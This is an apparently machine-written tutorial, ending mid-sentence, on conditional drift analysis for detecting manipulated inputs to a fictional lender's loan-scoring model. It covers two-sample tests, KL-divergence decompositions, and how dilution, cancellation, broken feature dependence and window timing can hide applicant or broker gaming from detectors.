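# Conditional drift analysis for detecting manipulated model inputs

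## Drift tests and adversarial drift

Drift detection checks whether the data reaching a deployed machine-learning model still resemble the data used to build and test it. Operators usually run a statistical test of whether a sample of recent inputs and a sample of older ones could have come from the same source. Conditional drift analysis makes this comparison among similar cases, for instance within one group of customers, instead of across all the data at once. This matters most when people have a reason to alter their inputs, because someone who knows roughly how a model works can often change an input in a way that barely affects the overall statistics.

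A fictional lender uses a model to score loan applications. Each application's features, written X, are stated income, existing debts, months in the current job, occupation, and the amount requested. The label, Y, is whether the borrower repays, which the lender learns only months or years later. The lender keeps 5,000 applications from the spring in which it validated the model. These are its reference sample, the past inputs that represent normal conditions. The 1,000 applications from last month are its deployment sample, the recent inputs it wants to compare with the reference.

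### What can drift

A distribution gives the frequency of each value or combination of values. The marginal distribution of income describes income alone. The joint distribution of income and debt describes the pairs, and the conditional distribution of debt given income describes the debts of applicants who state a particular income, such as 40,000. The joint distribution determines the marginal and conditional ones, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. For example, the marginal distributions of income and debt can be identical in two months even if high incomes go with high debts in one month and with low debts in the other.

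Drift is a change in the distribution of the data between the reference period and the deployment period. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, write it as $P_t(X,Y) \neq P_{t+w}(X,Y)$ for two times t and t+w. The joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)$, and the usual kinds of drift differ in which factor changes. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, more self-employed people apply for loans, but a self-employed applicant with given figures is as likely to repay as before. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when more of the applicants will default but the applications of future defaulters look the same as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), as when applicants with the same figures repay less often than they used to.

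Papers define "concept drift" differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves the term for cases where P(X) stays fixed, *Drift Happens* (2026) drops that condition, and Khan and Sadaoui apply it to any change in the joint distribution. They call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift", and they classify card fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. This classification seems too simple, because a new tactic can change both distributions. If some applicants who earn 32,000 start to state 45,000, the marginal distribution of stated income shifts, so P(X) changes. But the people who state 45,000 now include some who earn much less, so their repayment rate falls and P(Y|X) changes too.

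The lender can see only the change in P(X) in time to act on it. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl point out in *The Window Dilemma* (2026) that a detector without labels can detect only changes in the features. They also show that the measured change depends heavily on where the operator splits the data. In their example, the mean of a single variable climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over a hundred time steps. Splitting the period in the middle gives two samples whose means are about 5 apart, half the distance between the starting and final states. A lender that pools a whole quarter of data while a trick is still spreading among applicants will similarly underestimate the change it causes.

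### The logic of a two-sample test

Two samples from the same source will differ somewhat by chance, so the lender needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be due to chance. A two-sample test is such a rule. Its null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the test in four steps. The statistician first chooses a significance level α, often 0.05, and then computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be large when the distributions differ. The third step is to compute the p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Finally, the statistician rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

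The p-value is calculated on the assumption that nothing has changed, so it is not the probability that nothing has changed. The significance level α controls the rate of false alarms. A lender that tests stable data every week at α = 0.05 should expect two or three false alarms a year.

A drift test can also miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions differ in a particular way, given particular sample sizes. For given sample sizes, no test can have high power against every possible change, so any statement about power has to specify the kind of change expected. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows this with an example. Suppose m² points are drawn from the reference distribution, and the new distribution consists of just those points, each equally likely. The new distribution is very different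 from the reference because it can produce only a finite list of values. Yet a sample of m points from it will contain no repeats more than half the time, and in that case it looks exactly like a fresh sample from the reference distribution.

### Tests on one feature

The simplest test compares two shares. Suppose that 30% of the applicants in the reference sample state an income above 40,000 and 34% in the deployment sample do. The two-proportion z-test divides the difference by its standard error under the null hypothesis:

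$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_0}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ are the two shares, $n_0$ and $n_1$ the sample sizes, and $\hat p$ the share in the pooled data, 30.7%. The standard error is 0.016 and z is 2.5. Under the null hypothesis, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.012 and the lender rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. If the true shares are 30% and 34%, the test will reject about 70% of the time with samples of this size. If the true shares differ by one percentage point, it will reject about 10% of the time. With more than two categories, such as occupations, the lender can use Pearson's chi-squared test, whose statistic equals z squared when there are two categories.

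The income cutoff of 40,000 was arbitrary, and the lender must choose it before looking at the data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no cutoff. Let $F_0(z)$ and $F_1(z)$ be the fractions of the two samples with incomes at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between these curves, $\sup_z |F_0(z) - F_1(z)|$. It responds to a change anywhere in the distribution and requires no assumption about its shape, but it is less sensitive than the z-test to a change at a cutoff chosen in advance. With 5,000 and 1,000 applications, the gap must reach about 0.047 for rejection at the 5% level. If the gap of 0.04 at 40,000 is the largest, the lender will not reject, although the z-test there did.

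Testing many features also increases false alarms. With 20 tests at the 5% level, chance alone produces an average of one per round. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) handle this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests K and rejects only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. For 20 features the threshold is 0.0025, so the z-test's p-value of 0.012 is no longer significant.

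### Tests on the whole application

Feature-by-feature tests look only at marginal distributions. To compare joint distributions, an operator can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions computed from pairwise similarities. It needs a kernel, a function k that measures how alike two applications are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical applications and falls towards 0 as their features move apart; Rabanser and colleagues set the rate of that fall by the median distance between points in the pooled data. For reference applications $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and deployment applications $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the unbiased estimate that Gretton and colleagues derive is

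$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The estimate is the average similarity within the reference sample plus the average similarity within the deployment sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two samples. If these averages are 0.52, 0.55 and 0.50, the estimate is 0.07. When both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about the same, so the estimate is close to zero and sometimes slightly negative.

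The kernel determines which differences between distributions MMD can detect. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in the weight of their tails. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. An MMD of 0.07 means little by itself because, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) stresses, values under different kernels are not comparable.

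The permutation test turns such a number into a p-value. If the null hypothesis holds, the labels "reference" and "deployment" are arbitrary, and any other assignment of them to the 6,000 applications was equally likely. So the lender pools the applications, shuffles the labels, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one}\}}{B+1}$$

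If 11 of 999 shuffles reach the observed value, p is 0.012. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/(B+1), which matters when a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold. A lender with a corrected threshold of 0.0025 would never raise an alarm with 199 shuffles, because p cannot fall below 0.005.

The method is attractive because it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any sample size, provided that the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis (*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, 2024). Loan data can break this condition. If one broker files fifty near-identical applications in a week, they all land in the deployment sample, but shuffling spreads them across both samples, so the lender may get an alarm just because the broker was busy. The method is also slow, but *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample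 Test* (2022) offers a variant that is hundreds of times faster and loses a factor of about √2 in power.

A classifier can also do the comparing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label every reference application 0 and every deployment application 1, shuffle them, split them into a training part and a test part, train a classifier to predict the label, and measure its accuracy on the test part. If the two distributions are the same, there is nothing to learn and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. Say the lender takes equal numbers, 1,000 applications from each sample, and keeps half of the total for testing. Accuracy above roughly 52.6% then leads to rejection at the 5% level. For a classifier whose true accuracy is ½ + ε, with $n_{te}$ test cases, they give the approximate power as

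$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_{te}} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the lender's 1,000 test cases this gives 16% at a true accuracy of 51%, 60% at 53% and 94% at 55%. The classifier has one practical advantage over the MMD, which is that the lender can look at the applications it assigned most confidently to the deployment sample and see what is new about them. Against that, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) objects that the data spent on training are lost to the test, and that a count of right and wrong answers is a coarse statistic that costs power.

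Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on two datasets of small images to which they had added artificial shifts. To their surprise, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. The classifier detected 21% of the shifts from 100 deployment images and 67% from 10,000. The best pipeline applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the outputs of an existing image classifier. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten. The ranking of methods may not carry over from images to loan forms. The loss of power when only a fraction of the inputs change is more general, and manipulation tends to change only a fraction of them.

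### When someone causes the drift on purpose

The discussion so far applies regardless of why the data changed. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) argue that the cause matters a great deal. They take the term "adversarial drift" from *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) and describe it by three characteristics: only the malicious class of inputs changes, the change depends on the deployed classifier because the adversary studies it before trying to evade it, and the change is intended to make the classifier fail.

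They model the adversary's work in two phases. First, the adversary submits variations of one starting input and notes which ones the classifier accepts. Then the adversary blends the accepted inputs, adds small random changes for variety, and submits the results in bulk. A loan broker with many clients could do much the same, and might find that the score jumps at 24 months in the current job. The lender would then receive more applications listing 24 or 25 months. If the lender switched to a model that ignores job tenure, that drift would stop and another would begin in another feature.

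For lending, restricting adversarial drift to a malicious class is a little too strict, because some applicants who would have repaid anyway will also round their tenure up to 24 months. Dependence on the model is a more useful criterion, and it is enough to distinguish adversarial drift from seasonal change. More people, both good and bad risks, apply for small loans before the holidays. They would do so under any scoring model, and the pattern returns the next year. Khan and Sadaoui call this recurrent drift.

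Honest improvement is harder to distinguish from gaming, which is manipulation that raises the score without improving what the score should measure. Suppose the lender publishes that low card debt raises the score, and applicants respond by paying off their cards. This change depends on the deployed model, but the applicants have become better risks, so their scores should rise and the model does not fail. An applicant who weighs the reward against the effort may well prefer gaming, since moving the card debt to a relative's account for a month produces the same entry on the form. The two responses look the same in the distribution of stated card debt. They differ in repayment, which the lender will not observe for a long time, and perhaps in how card debt now fits with the rest of the application. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) therefore proposes sorting drift by the mechanism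 that changed, though a lender with only the inputs has to infer that mechanism.

Most drift detectors do not account for an adversary. Sethi and Kantardzic criticise detector designers for treating drift as a benign change that retraining will fix, when an adversary will study the retrained model, and possibly the detector, and adapt again. Their own detector exploits the dependence on the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues state that they do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. If manipulated applications copy honest ones in every feature, no analysis of those features will separate them. How ordinary drift and deliberate evasion interact is still poorly understood, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware.

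If seasonal change sets off the lender's drift alarm every December, the natural response is to make the alarm less sensitive. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, observe that this also hides the changes the operator wants to find. They propose instead to choose a context variable C, whose own distribution may change without raising an alarm, and to test for changes that C does not explain. The null hypothesis of an aggregate test is $P_0(X) = P_1(X)$, where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the reference and deployment periods. The lender uses it to compare this month's applications with last spring's, either pooled or one feature at a time. The null hypothesis of a conditional test is $P_0(X|C=c) = P_1(X|C=c)$ for the contexts c that occur in the deployment period. The lender uses it to check whether applicants in the same occupation who ask for the same amount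 still state the incomes, debts and job tenures that such applicants used to state.

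## How a manipulation stays hidden in aggregate statistics

An aggregate test and a conditional test can disagree about the same applications. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence shows how much of a change each of them has to work with. It measures how far a deployment distribution $P_1$ lies from a reference distribution $P_0$:

$$D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_x P_1(x)\log\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $P_0$ and $P_1$ changes its value. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, prefer this order for changes over time because an analyst would rather ask how likely the new data are under the old model than the reverse. The lender can run all the tests without estimating the divergence. It serves here as a yardstick because it governs how hard two distributions are to tell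 apart, as Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*.

### What leaving out the group costs

Let G be the broker who submitted an application. The lender records the broker, but the broker is not one of the features X. For any single application, the log ratio in the formula splits into a part for the broker and a part for the features given the broker:

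$$\log\frac{P_1(x,g)}{P_0(x,g)}=\log\frac{P_1(g)}{P_0(g)}+\log\frac{P_1(x|g)}{P_0(x|g)}$$

Averaging over the deployment distribution gives the chain rule:

$$D\big(P_1(X,G)\,\|\,P_0(X,G)\big)=D\big(P_1(G)\,\|\,P_0(G)\big)+\sum_g P_1(g)\,D\big(P_1(X|g)\,\|\,P_0(X|g)\big)$$

The total change equals the change in the brokers' shares of the business plus the average change among each broker's clients. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) uses the names "marginal divergence" and "average conditional divergence" for these two parts. The equation is exact, but the parts are not entirely separate, because the second uses the deployment shares as weights. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly spoils the additivity and see no way to avoid this.

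The same total also splits the other way round, with the features first:

$$D\big(P_1(X,G)\,\|\,P_0(X,G)\big)=D\big(P_1(X)\,\|\,P_0(X)\big)+\sum_x P_1(x)\,D\big(P_1(G|x)\,\|\,P_0(G|x)\big)$$

A test that ignores the broker measures only the divergence of the features and omits the sum on the right, which measures how far the mix of brokers behind each kind of application has changed. That sum is never negative, so ignoring the broker can reduce the divergence but cannot increase it. *Model averaging approaches to data subset selection* (2023) gives the general rule that a transformation of the data lowers the KL divergence if it discards relevant information, and preserves it only if it is "sufficient", meaning that it keeps everything that helps to distinguish the two distributions.

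### When an aggregate test misses nothing

Suppose the lender groups applications by occupation instead of by broker. Occupation is one of the features, so the application determines the group. The probability P(G|x) is then 1 for one occupation and 0 for the rest in both periods, so the sum that the aggregate test loses is zero and all of the divergence is present in the features.

The best argument for aggregate testing is that some tests are consistent, meaning that their power approaches 1 as the samples grow, for any fixed difference between the distributions. Reddi and colleagues note that the MMD permutation test with the Gaussian kernel is consistent, and *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) proves the same for a newer variant. With unlimited data, then, an MMD test on whole applications will detect any fixed change within any occupation, and splitting by occupation adds no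 information.

Consistency describes how a test performs with unlimited data, so it does not guarantee that the lender will detect a manipulation in 1,000 applications. It also assumes a fixed change, whereas someone who studies the lender can make the manipulation smaller as the lender's samples get bigger. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016), many kernels lead to consistent tests but differ in their power on finite samples.

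Unchanged features also make a manipulation harder to detect. Reddi and colleagues took two normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single feature, then added more and more features that were the same in both. The KL divergence stayed at ½, but the power of the MMD test fell for every kernel width they tried. Earlier simulations had suggested that MMD works well with many features, but some of those simulations shifted the mean in every feature, so the divergence grew with the number of features and made the task artificially easier. A loan form with forty fields, of which applicants falsify one, is much more like the case where only one feature differs.

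Even in the best case, therefore, conditioning gives more statistical power from the same data and an alarm that identifies where the drift occurred. A fraud team can investigate an alarm such as "Electricians now state longer job tenures than electricians used to." Gower-Winter and colleagues complain that few detectors report more than when a drift happened, which is very little for an operator to work with.

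A test can miss a change because it is underpowered or because it is blind to the change. An underpowered test uses a quantity that changes too little to stand out from chance, so more data will help. A blind test uses a quantity that does not change at all, so it rejects the null hypothesis no more often than it would on stable data, however many applications the lender has. The mechanisms below differ in which of these problems they cause, and for which tests.

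### Dilution

Suppose one broker's clients make up 5% of all applications, and the lender compares 10,000 reference applications with 10,000 new ones. In the reference sample, 20% of applicants say they have been in their job for two to three years, as do 20% of this broker's clients. The broker then coaches clients to claim enough time in their job to get past the jump in the score at 24 months, and the share of them claiming two to three years rises to 30%. If nobody else changes, the overall share rises only to 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% = 20.5%.

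| | All applications | The broker's clients |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per window | 10,000 | 500 |
| Share, reference to deployment | 20% to 20.5% | 20% to 30% |
| z | 0.88 | 3.65 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.38 | 0.0003 |

The z-test on all applications has about 14% power to detect this change, not much above its false-alarm rate of 5%. On the broker's clients alone, it has about 95% power, although it uses one-twentieth of the data. The lender would need about 170,000 applications per window to get a z of 3.65 from the overall share.

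Among the broker's clients, the divergence between 30% and 20% is 0.0282 (with natural logarithms), and weighting it by their 5% share gives 0.00141. Since no broker's share of the business has changed, this is also the total divergence for attribute and broker together. The divergence for the pooled attribute, between 20.5% and 20%, is 0.000078, about one eighteenth of the total. The rest comes from a change in the link between attribute and broker. The broker's share of the applications that state two to three years in the job rose from 5% in the reference sample to 7.3% in the deployment sample.

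The fraction is close to one twentieth because pooling leaves roughly a fraction w of the divergence, where w is the affected group's share of the data. When a share p changes by a small amount δ, the divergence is approximately $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$. If the change affects only that group, the overall share moves by wδ, so the pooled divergence is proportional to $w^2\delta^2$, while the average divergence within groups is proportional to $w\delta^2$. Pooling therefore multiplies z by about √w. The pooled test can still detect the change in principle, because wδ is not zero, but for a group that makes up 1% of applications, pooling reduces the divergence by a factor of about a hundred.

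In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) measured dilution on artificial loan applications. They trained a small decision tree to predict approvals, then gradually changed the approval rule for only a randomly chosen subgroup, such as applicants in a certain range of ages and salaries. When the subgroup was 2% of the data, the tree's accuracy inside it fell to zero, while overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Four common detectors monitored the tree's errors in streams of 200 batches of 1,000 applications. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, and none was satisfactory below that. The false-alarm rate hardly depended on the size of the subgroup, so the failures were almost all missed drifts.

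The 10% mark is specific to this set-up, which if anything made detection easier than it would be in practice. The detectors had the correct answer for every application, which a real lender would have to wait years for, and Giobergia and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on the same kind of data. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) similarly reports higher detection rates for global drifts than for local ones. The hardest case there was a local drift in a single class, which is also the closest to what a manipulator would produce.

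Running a separate detector in each part of the data can recover the lost signal. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) compares one global ADWIN detector with a set of local ones. ADWIN lengthens its window of past data while the data is stable and shortens it when the average changes. The windows kept growing in stable regions and collapsed repeatedly in drifting ones, a pattern that global error statistics can dilute. Using many detectors produced the benefit only when the regions were meaningful.

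Practitioners seem to have reached a similar conclusion from experience. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes teams that split their metrics by customer segment because the totals hide problems, a practice that came up in four of seven sessions. The same practitioners can easily detect shifts but find it hard to tell technical failures from harmless changes. Splitting the data makes this harder in one respect, because testing many segments, like testing many features, requires a correction for false alarms.

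The group-share term in the chain rule can be much larger than the within-group terms. If the broker in the example had coached nobody but had grown from 5% to 8% of the business, the divergence would have been 0.0081, nearly six times as large as the effect of the coaching. A test on features and brokers together would react mainly to this growth, which may be innocent or may come from the broker flooding the lender with invented applications that all look ordinary. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) discusses the medical version of this problem, in which the mix of patients changes but no single image looks atypical, so methods that search for unusual individual inputs cannot find the shift. Whether or not the broker's growth is innocent, the lender will want to look at the shares and the within-group changes separately.

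### Cancellation

In the dilution example, the distribution of answers from unaffected applicants stayed the same. If it shifts in the opposite direction to the manipulation, the overall change can disappear. Say half of the applications come through brokers and half through the lender's website, and in both halves 20% of applicants state two to three years in the job. Coaching by brokers raises the share in their half to 30%. In the same month, an advertising campaign attracts people who have just started new jobs, and the share in the website's half falls to 10%, so the overall share stays at 20%.

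With 5,000 applications per half in each window, z is about 11.5 for the brokers and −14 for the website. The average divergence within the halves is 0.032, more than twenty times the total in the dilution example. The pooled distribution of the attribute has not changed, so no test of that attribute alone can detect these shifts. A joint test of all features can detect them if the lender includes the channel as a feature, because the relationship between channel and tenure has clearly changed.

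Perfect cancellation is unlikely unless someone arranges it. Partial cancellation is much more likely and can be enough to hide the change. If the website's half fell only to 12%, the overall share would rise to 21% and z would be 1.75, just short of significance at the 5% level, even though both halves had changed greatly. A manipulator can also cause cancellation deliberately by submitting decoys, such as genuine-looking applications with short tenures to balance the long ones. This takes effort and some knowledge of which totals the lender watches.

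A change in the groups' shares of applications can also hide a manipulation. Suppose the attribute starts at 10% among website applicants and 30% among brokers' clients, with equal numbers of each, so the overall rate is 20%. Both groups then inflate their tenures, and the rates rise to 15% and 35%. If the website's share of applications grows from a half to three quarters at the same time, the overall rate is 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 35%, which is still 20%, even though manipulation has increased in both groups. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which the trend in pooled data differs from the trends in the subgroups. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, gives several examples from online behaviour where the pooled trend leads to wrong conclusions about individuals.

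Budhathoki and colleagues encountered cancellation when explaining changes in a single variable. They treat the data as the product of several causal mechanisms, replace the old mechanisms with the new ones step by step, and average over all possible orders to calculate each mechanism's contribution. Some contributions are negative because replacing a mechanism can move the variable's distribution back towards where it started. The mechanisms' divergences add up to the total for the joint distribution, but not after the other variables are summed out. The researchers exclude adversarial changes from their analysis, but the same arithmetic applies to deliberate changes too.

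### Broken dependence between features

So far the hidden variable has been a group. It can just as well be another feature. With two features, the chain rule reads

$$D\big(P_1(X_1,X_2)\,\|\,P_0(X_1,X_2)\big)=D\big(P_1(X_1)\,\|\,P_0(X_1)\big)+\sum_{x_1}P_1(x_1)\,D\big(P_1(X_2|x_1)\,\|\,P_0(X_2|x_1)\big)$$

If a manipulation leaves the marginal distributions of $X_1$ and $X_2$ unchanged, the divergence of each feature alone is zero, and only the dependence between them changes.

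Someone who invents applications could easily change how features relate to each other without changing how often each value occurs. The obvious method is to fill in each field with a typical value, and a careful fraudster might copy the frequencies of genuine applications field by field. Suppose that half of genuine applicants have high incomes and half have high debts, and that 40% have both, 40% have neither, and 10% fall into each of the two mixed combinations. Invented applications with the same frequencies but independently chosen fields would put 25% in each combination. If these make up a tenth of the deployment sample, the shares become 38.5% for both, 38.5% for neither, and 11.5% for each mixed combination. Half of the applicants still have high incomes and half still have high debts, so tests on one feature at a time can't detect the change.

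Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, tested detectors on this kind of change. In one dataset, two normally distributed features are correlated and the drift reverses the sign of the correlation. In another, the points fill two overlapping squares and the drift rotates the pattern by 90 degrees. By default they added three features of pure noise. Over 500 runs for each setting, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature performed close to chance on both datasets, as theory predicts. A logistic regression trained to separate old data from new also did no better than guessing, because no straight line separates the old pattern from the new. So a test that uses all the features together can still miss a change if its model is too simple. Random forests did much better on the squares, whose edges suit decision trees, but had more trouble with the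 correlated normal features. Kernel tests such as MMD performed more evenly across the datasets.

So kernel tests can detect broken dependence, but they can be badly underpowered. The survey also added more noise features, and every method performed worse. Hinder and colleagues advise against feature-wise tests unless drift in the correlations alone is unimportant or very unlikely. I expect neither condition to hold for deliberate manipulation. Testing each feature given the others is a more direct way to look for such manipulation.

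An easier check is to plot the change in each feature alongside the change in their joint distribution. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) calls such a plot a concept drift map and illustrates it with electricity prices in two Australian states. One price accounts for the drift until May 1997, the other dominates briefly, and afterwards both contribute. If the joint line moves while the individual lines stay flat, the operator has reason to suspect that the dependence between the features has changed.

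### Averaging over time

Comparing two samples also averages over the time each one covers, which can hide a change even from a test that compares all features jointly. In a simple case from the survey, the data go from state A to state B and back to A. Splitting the period in the middle of B puts the same mixture in both halves. Similarly, if a broker coaches clients for the last two weeks of one month and the first two weeks of the next, a lender comparing the two months would see the same mixture in each.

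Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes escape in this way. They consider a detector that compares pairs of time windows, and they assume unlimited data, so that sampling error disappears and only blindness remains. The distance between distributions can be any that is zero only when the two are identical. Let $\mathcal D_t(S)$ be the share of inputs at time t that fall into some set S, for instance applications with 24 or 25 months of tenure. Their theorem is that the detector raises no alarm if and only if, for every set S and every pair of windows $W_1$ and $W_2$ that it compares,

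$$\frac{1}{P_T(W_1)}\int_{W_1}\mathcal D_t(S)\,dP_T(t)=\frac{1}{P_T(W_2)}\int_{W_2}\mathcal D_t(S)\,dP_T(t)$$

where $P_T$ describes how the observations are spread over time. In words, each share must have the same average over both windows. The distance measure does not appear in the condition, so replacing MMD with a better one changes nothing. Only the choice of windows matters. For three common choices, with a current window of length l that moves forward continuously and inputs that arrive at a steady rate, the undetectable changes are as follows.

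| Reference window | Changes that raise no alarm |
|---|---|
| The period of length l just before the current window | Patterns that repeat with period l |
| A fixed initial period | After that period, patterns that repeat with period l and have the same average as the initial period |
| Everything before the current window | Anything during the initial period, then a constant level equal to its average |

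A repeating pattern can go undetected when two adjacent sliding windows are compared. If a lender always compares the last seven days with the seven before, every window contains one Monday. Manipulated applications that arrive every Monday in equal numbers therefore contribute equally to both windows, wherever the boundary falls. The proof shows that the two windows' averages can stay equal only if the share of manipulated applications has the form $p(t)+t\,q(t)$, where p and q repeat with period l, the window length, and q averages zero. A share must stay between 0 and 1, so over unlimited time the growing part must vanish, leaving only the repeating part. In a finite record, swings that grow over time can also go undetected.

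The theorem applies only to patterns that have always repeated. If a manipulation starts on a particular Monday, comparing its first week with the week before does show a difference. In practice that difference may be too small to detect, and if the lender misses it, later weeks of the same pattern will not show it again. To escape entirely, the manipulation has to predate the monitoring or replace something with the same average. With a fixed reference window, a manipulator can move activity from one day to another, but cannot raise its weekly volume above the reference level without producing a difference that a large enough sample would reveal.

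Detectors that update in blocks are more vulnerable. A lender that runs one comparison per calendar month cannot detect any rearrangement within the month. Hinder and colleagues call such attacks trivial to construct.

They tested the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 points that switched between two very different distributions. The current window held 100 points, and the reference window held 100 or, in some tests with fixed and growing references, 150. A permutation test with MMD compared the two windows, and they recorded the smallest p-value for each stream. When the switching pattern repeated every 100 points, the detector with two sliding windows produced smallest p-values between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of 500 runs, far too high to raise an alarm. A fixed reference of 100 points failed in the same way. A fixed reference of 150 points gave p-values of practically zero,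 because it covered one and a half cycles and so contained a different mix of the two distributions than one full cycle. The theory correctly predicted the outcome for all but one combination of stream and windows.

Those p-values are suspiciously high. Hundreds of comparisons on stable random data would normally produce at least one p-value well below 0.27. They are probably this high because each window contained exactly the same number of points from each distribution, which makes the windows more alike than random samples would be. A real manipulator cannot control the rest of the lender's traffic so precisely, and Hinder and colleagues suspect that these attacks may be numerically unstable.

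A broker who knows that the lender's report comes out on the first of every month can time a manipulation so that averaging hides it. The survey by the same three authors cites theoretical work according to which averaging is not a problem in practice, since the chance of picking a split point that hides the drift completely is essentially zero. That argument is reasonable for natural drift, whose timing is unrelated to the split, but poor for drift that a broker has timed. A split that hides most of a change may also be as bad for the lender as one that hides all of it.

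The blind spot can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues applied a detector that compares two consecutive sliding windows to water networks, where leaks cause drift in pressure measurements, but so do daily and weekly rhythms in demand. With one-day windows the detector flagged the weekends, while with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak, because a weekly rhythm repeats with exactly the length of the window. A lender whose weekend applicants differ from its weekday applicants could choose seven-day windows for the same reason, but they would also hide the Monday scheme.

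Combining windows of different lengths leaves fewer changes undetected, because a change must then escape every detector. Suppose the lender compares adjacent seven-day windows and also adjacent ten-day windows. To escape both, a long-running pattern would have to repeat every seven days and every ten days. It would then also repeat every day, because going forward three seven-day steps and back two ten-day steps moves it by one day. The Monday scheme does not repeat daily, so the ten-day windows would reveal it, though they would also react to ordinary weekends. Adding fourteen-day windows would not help, since any pattern that repeats every seven days also repeats every fourteen.

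Using windows of different lengths also helps detect drift of different speeds. Gower-Winter and colleagues explain that short windows react quickly to fast drift, while slow drift needs long ones. They mention detectors that keep several reference windows of different sizes, and others, including ADWIN, that adapt the window to the data. Most detectors leave the length for the user to set.

The lender can also test for drift without splitting the period. Drift means that the distribution of applications depends on the date, so the lender can test whether applications and dates are statistically independent. Hinder and colleagues report that methods that analyse a whole block of data in this way are not vulnerable to attacks on the choice of windows. According to the survey, such a test usually needs more data to reach the same certainty.

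## Testing each feature given the others

Someone who takes over a sensor can record its readings on an ordinary day and replay them later. The replayed readings have the usual distribution, so a test on that sensor alone can't detect them. But they no longer fit the readings of neighbouring sensors, which still measure current conditions. An MMD test on all the sensors together can detect this mismatch, but it gives only one number for the whole network. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) uses the mismatch in a test designed to identify which sensors an adversary has taken over, so that the operator can inspect or reset them.

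A loan form raises the same problem if each field is treated as a sensor. Suppose the lender gets each applicant's debts from a credit register, while applicants state their own income and job tenure. A broker who cannot see the register can copy plausible incomes from old applications, which breaks only the dependence between income and debt.

### One hypothesis per feature

Let $x_j$ be one feature and $x_{-j}$ all the other features of the same application. For each feature, Kulinski and colleagues test the null hypothesis

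$$P_0(x_j\,|\,x_{-j})=P_1(x_j\,|\,x_{-j})\quad\text{for every } x_{-j}$$

against the alternative that the two sides differ for at least one $x_{-j}$. For income, the null hypothesis means that applicants with the same debts, tenure and requested amount still state the incomes that such applicants used to state. If the features are independent of each other, this reduces to the ordinary test on a marginal distribution.

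They measure the departure from the null hypothesis by the expected conditional distance,

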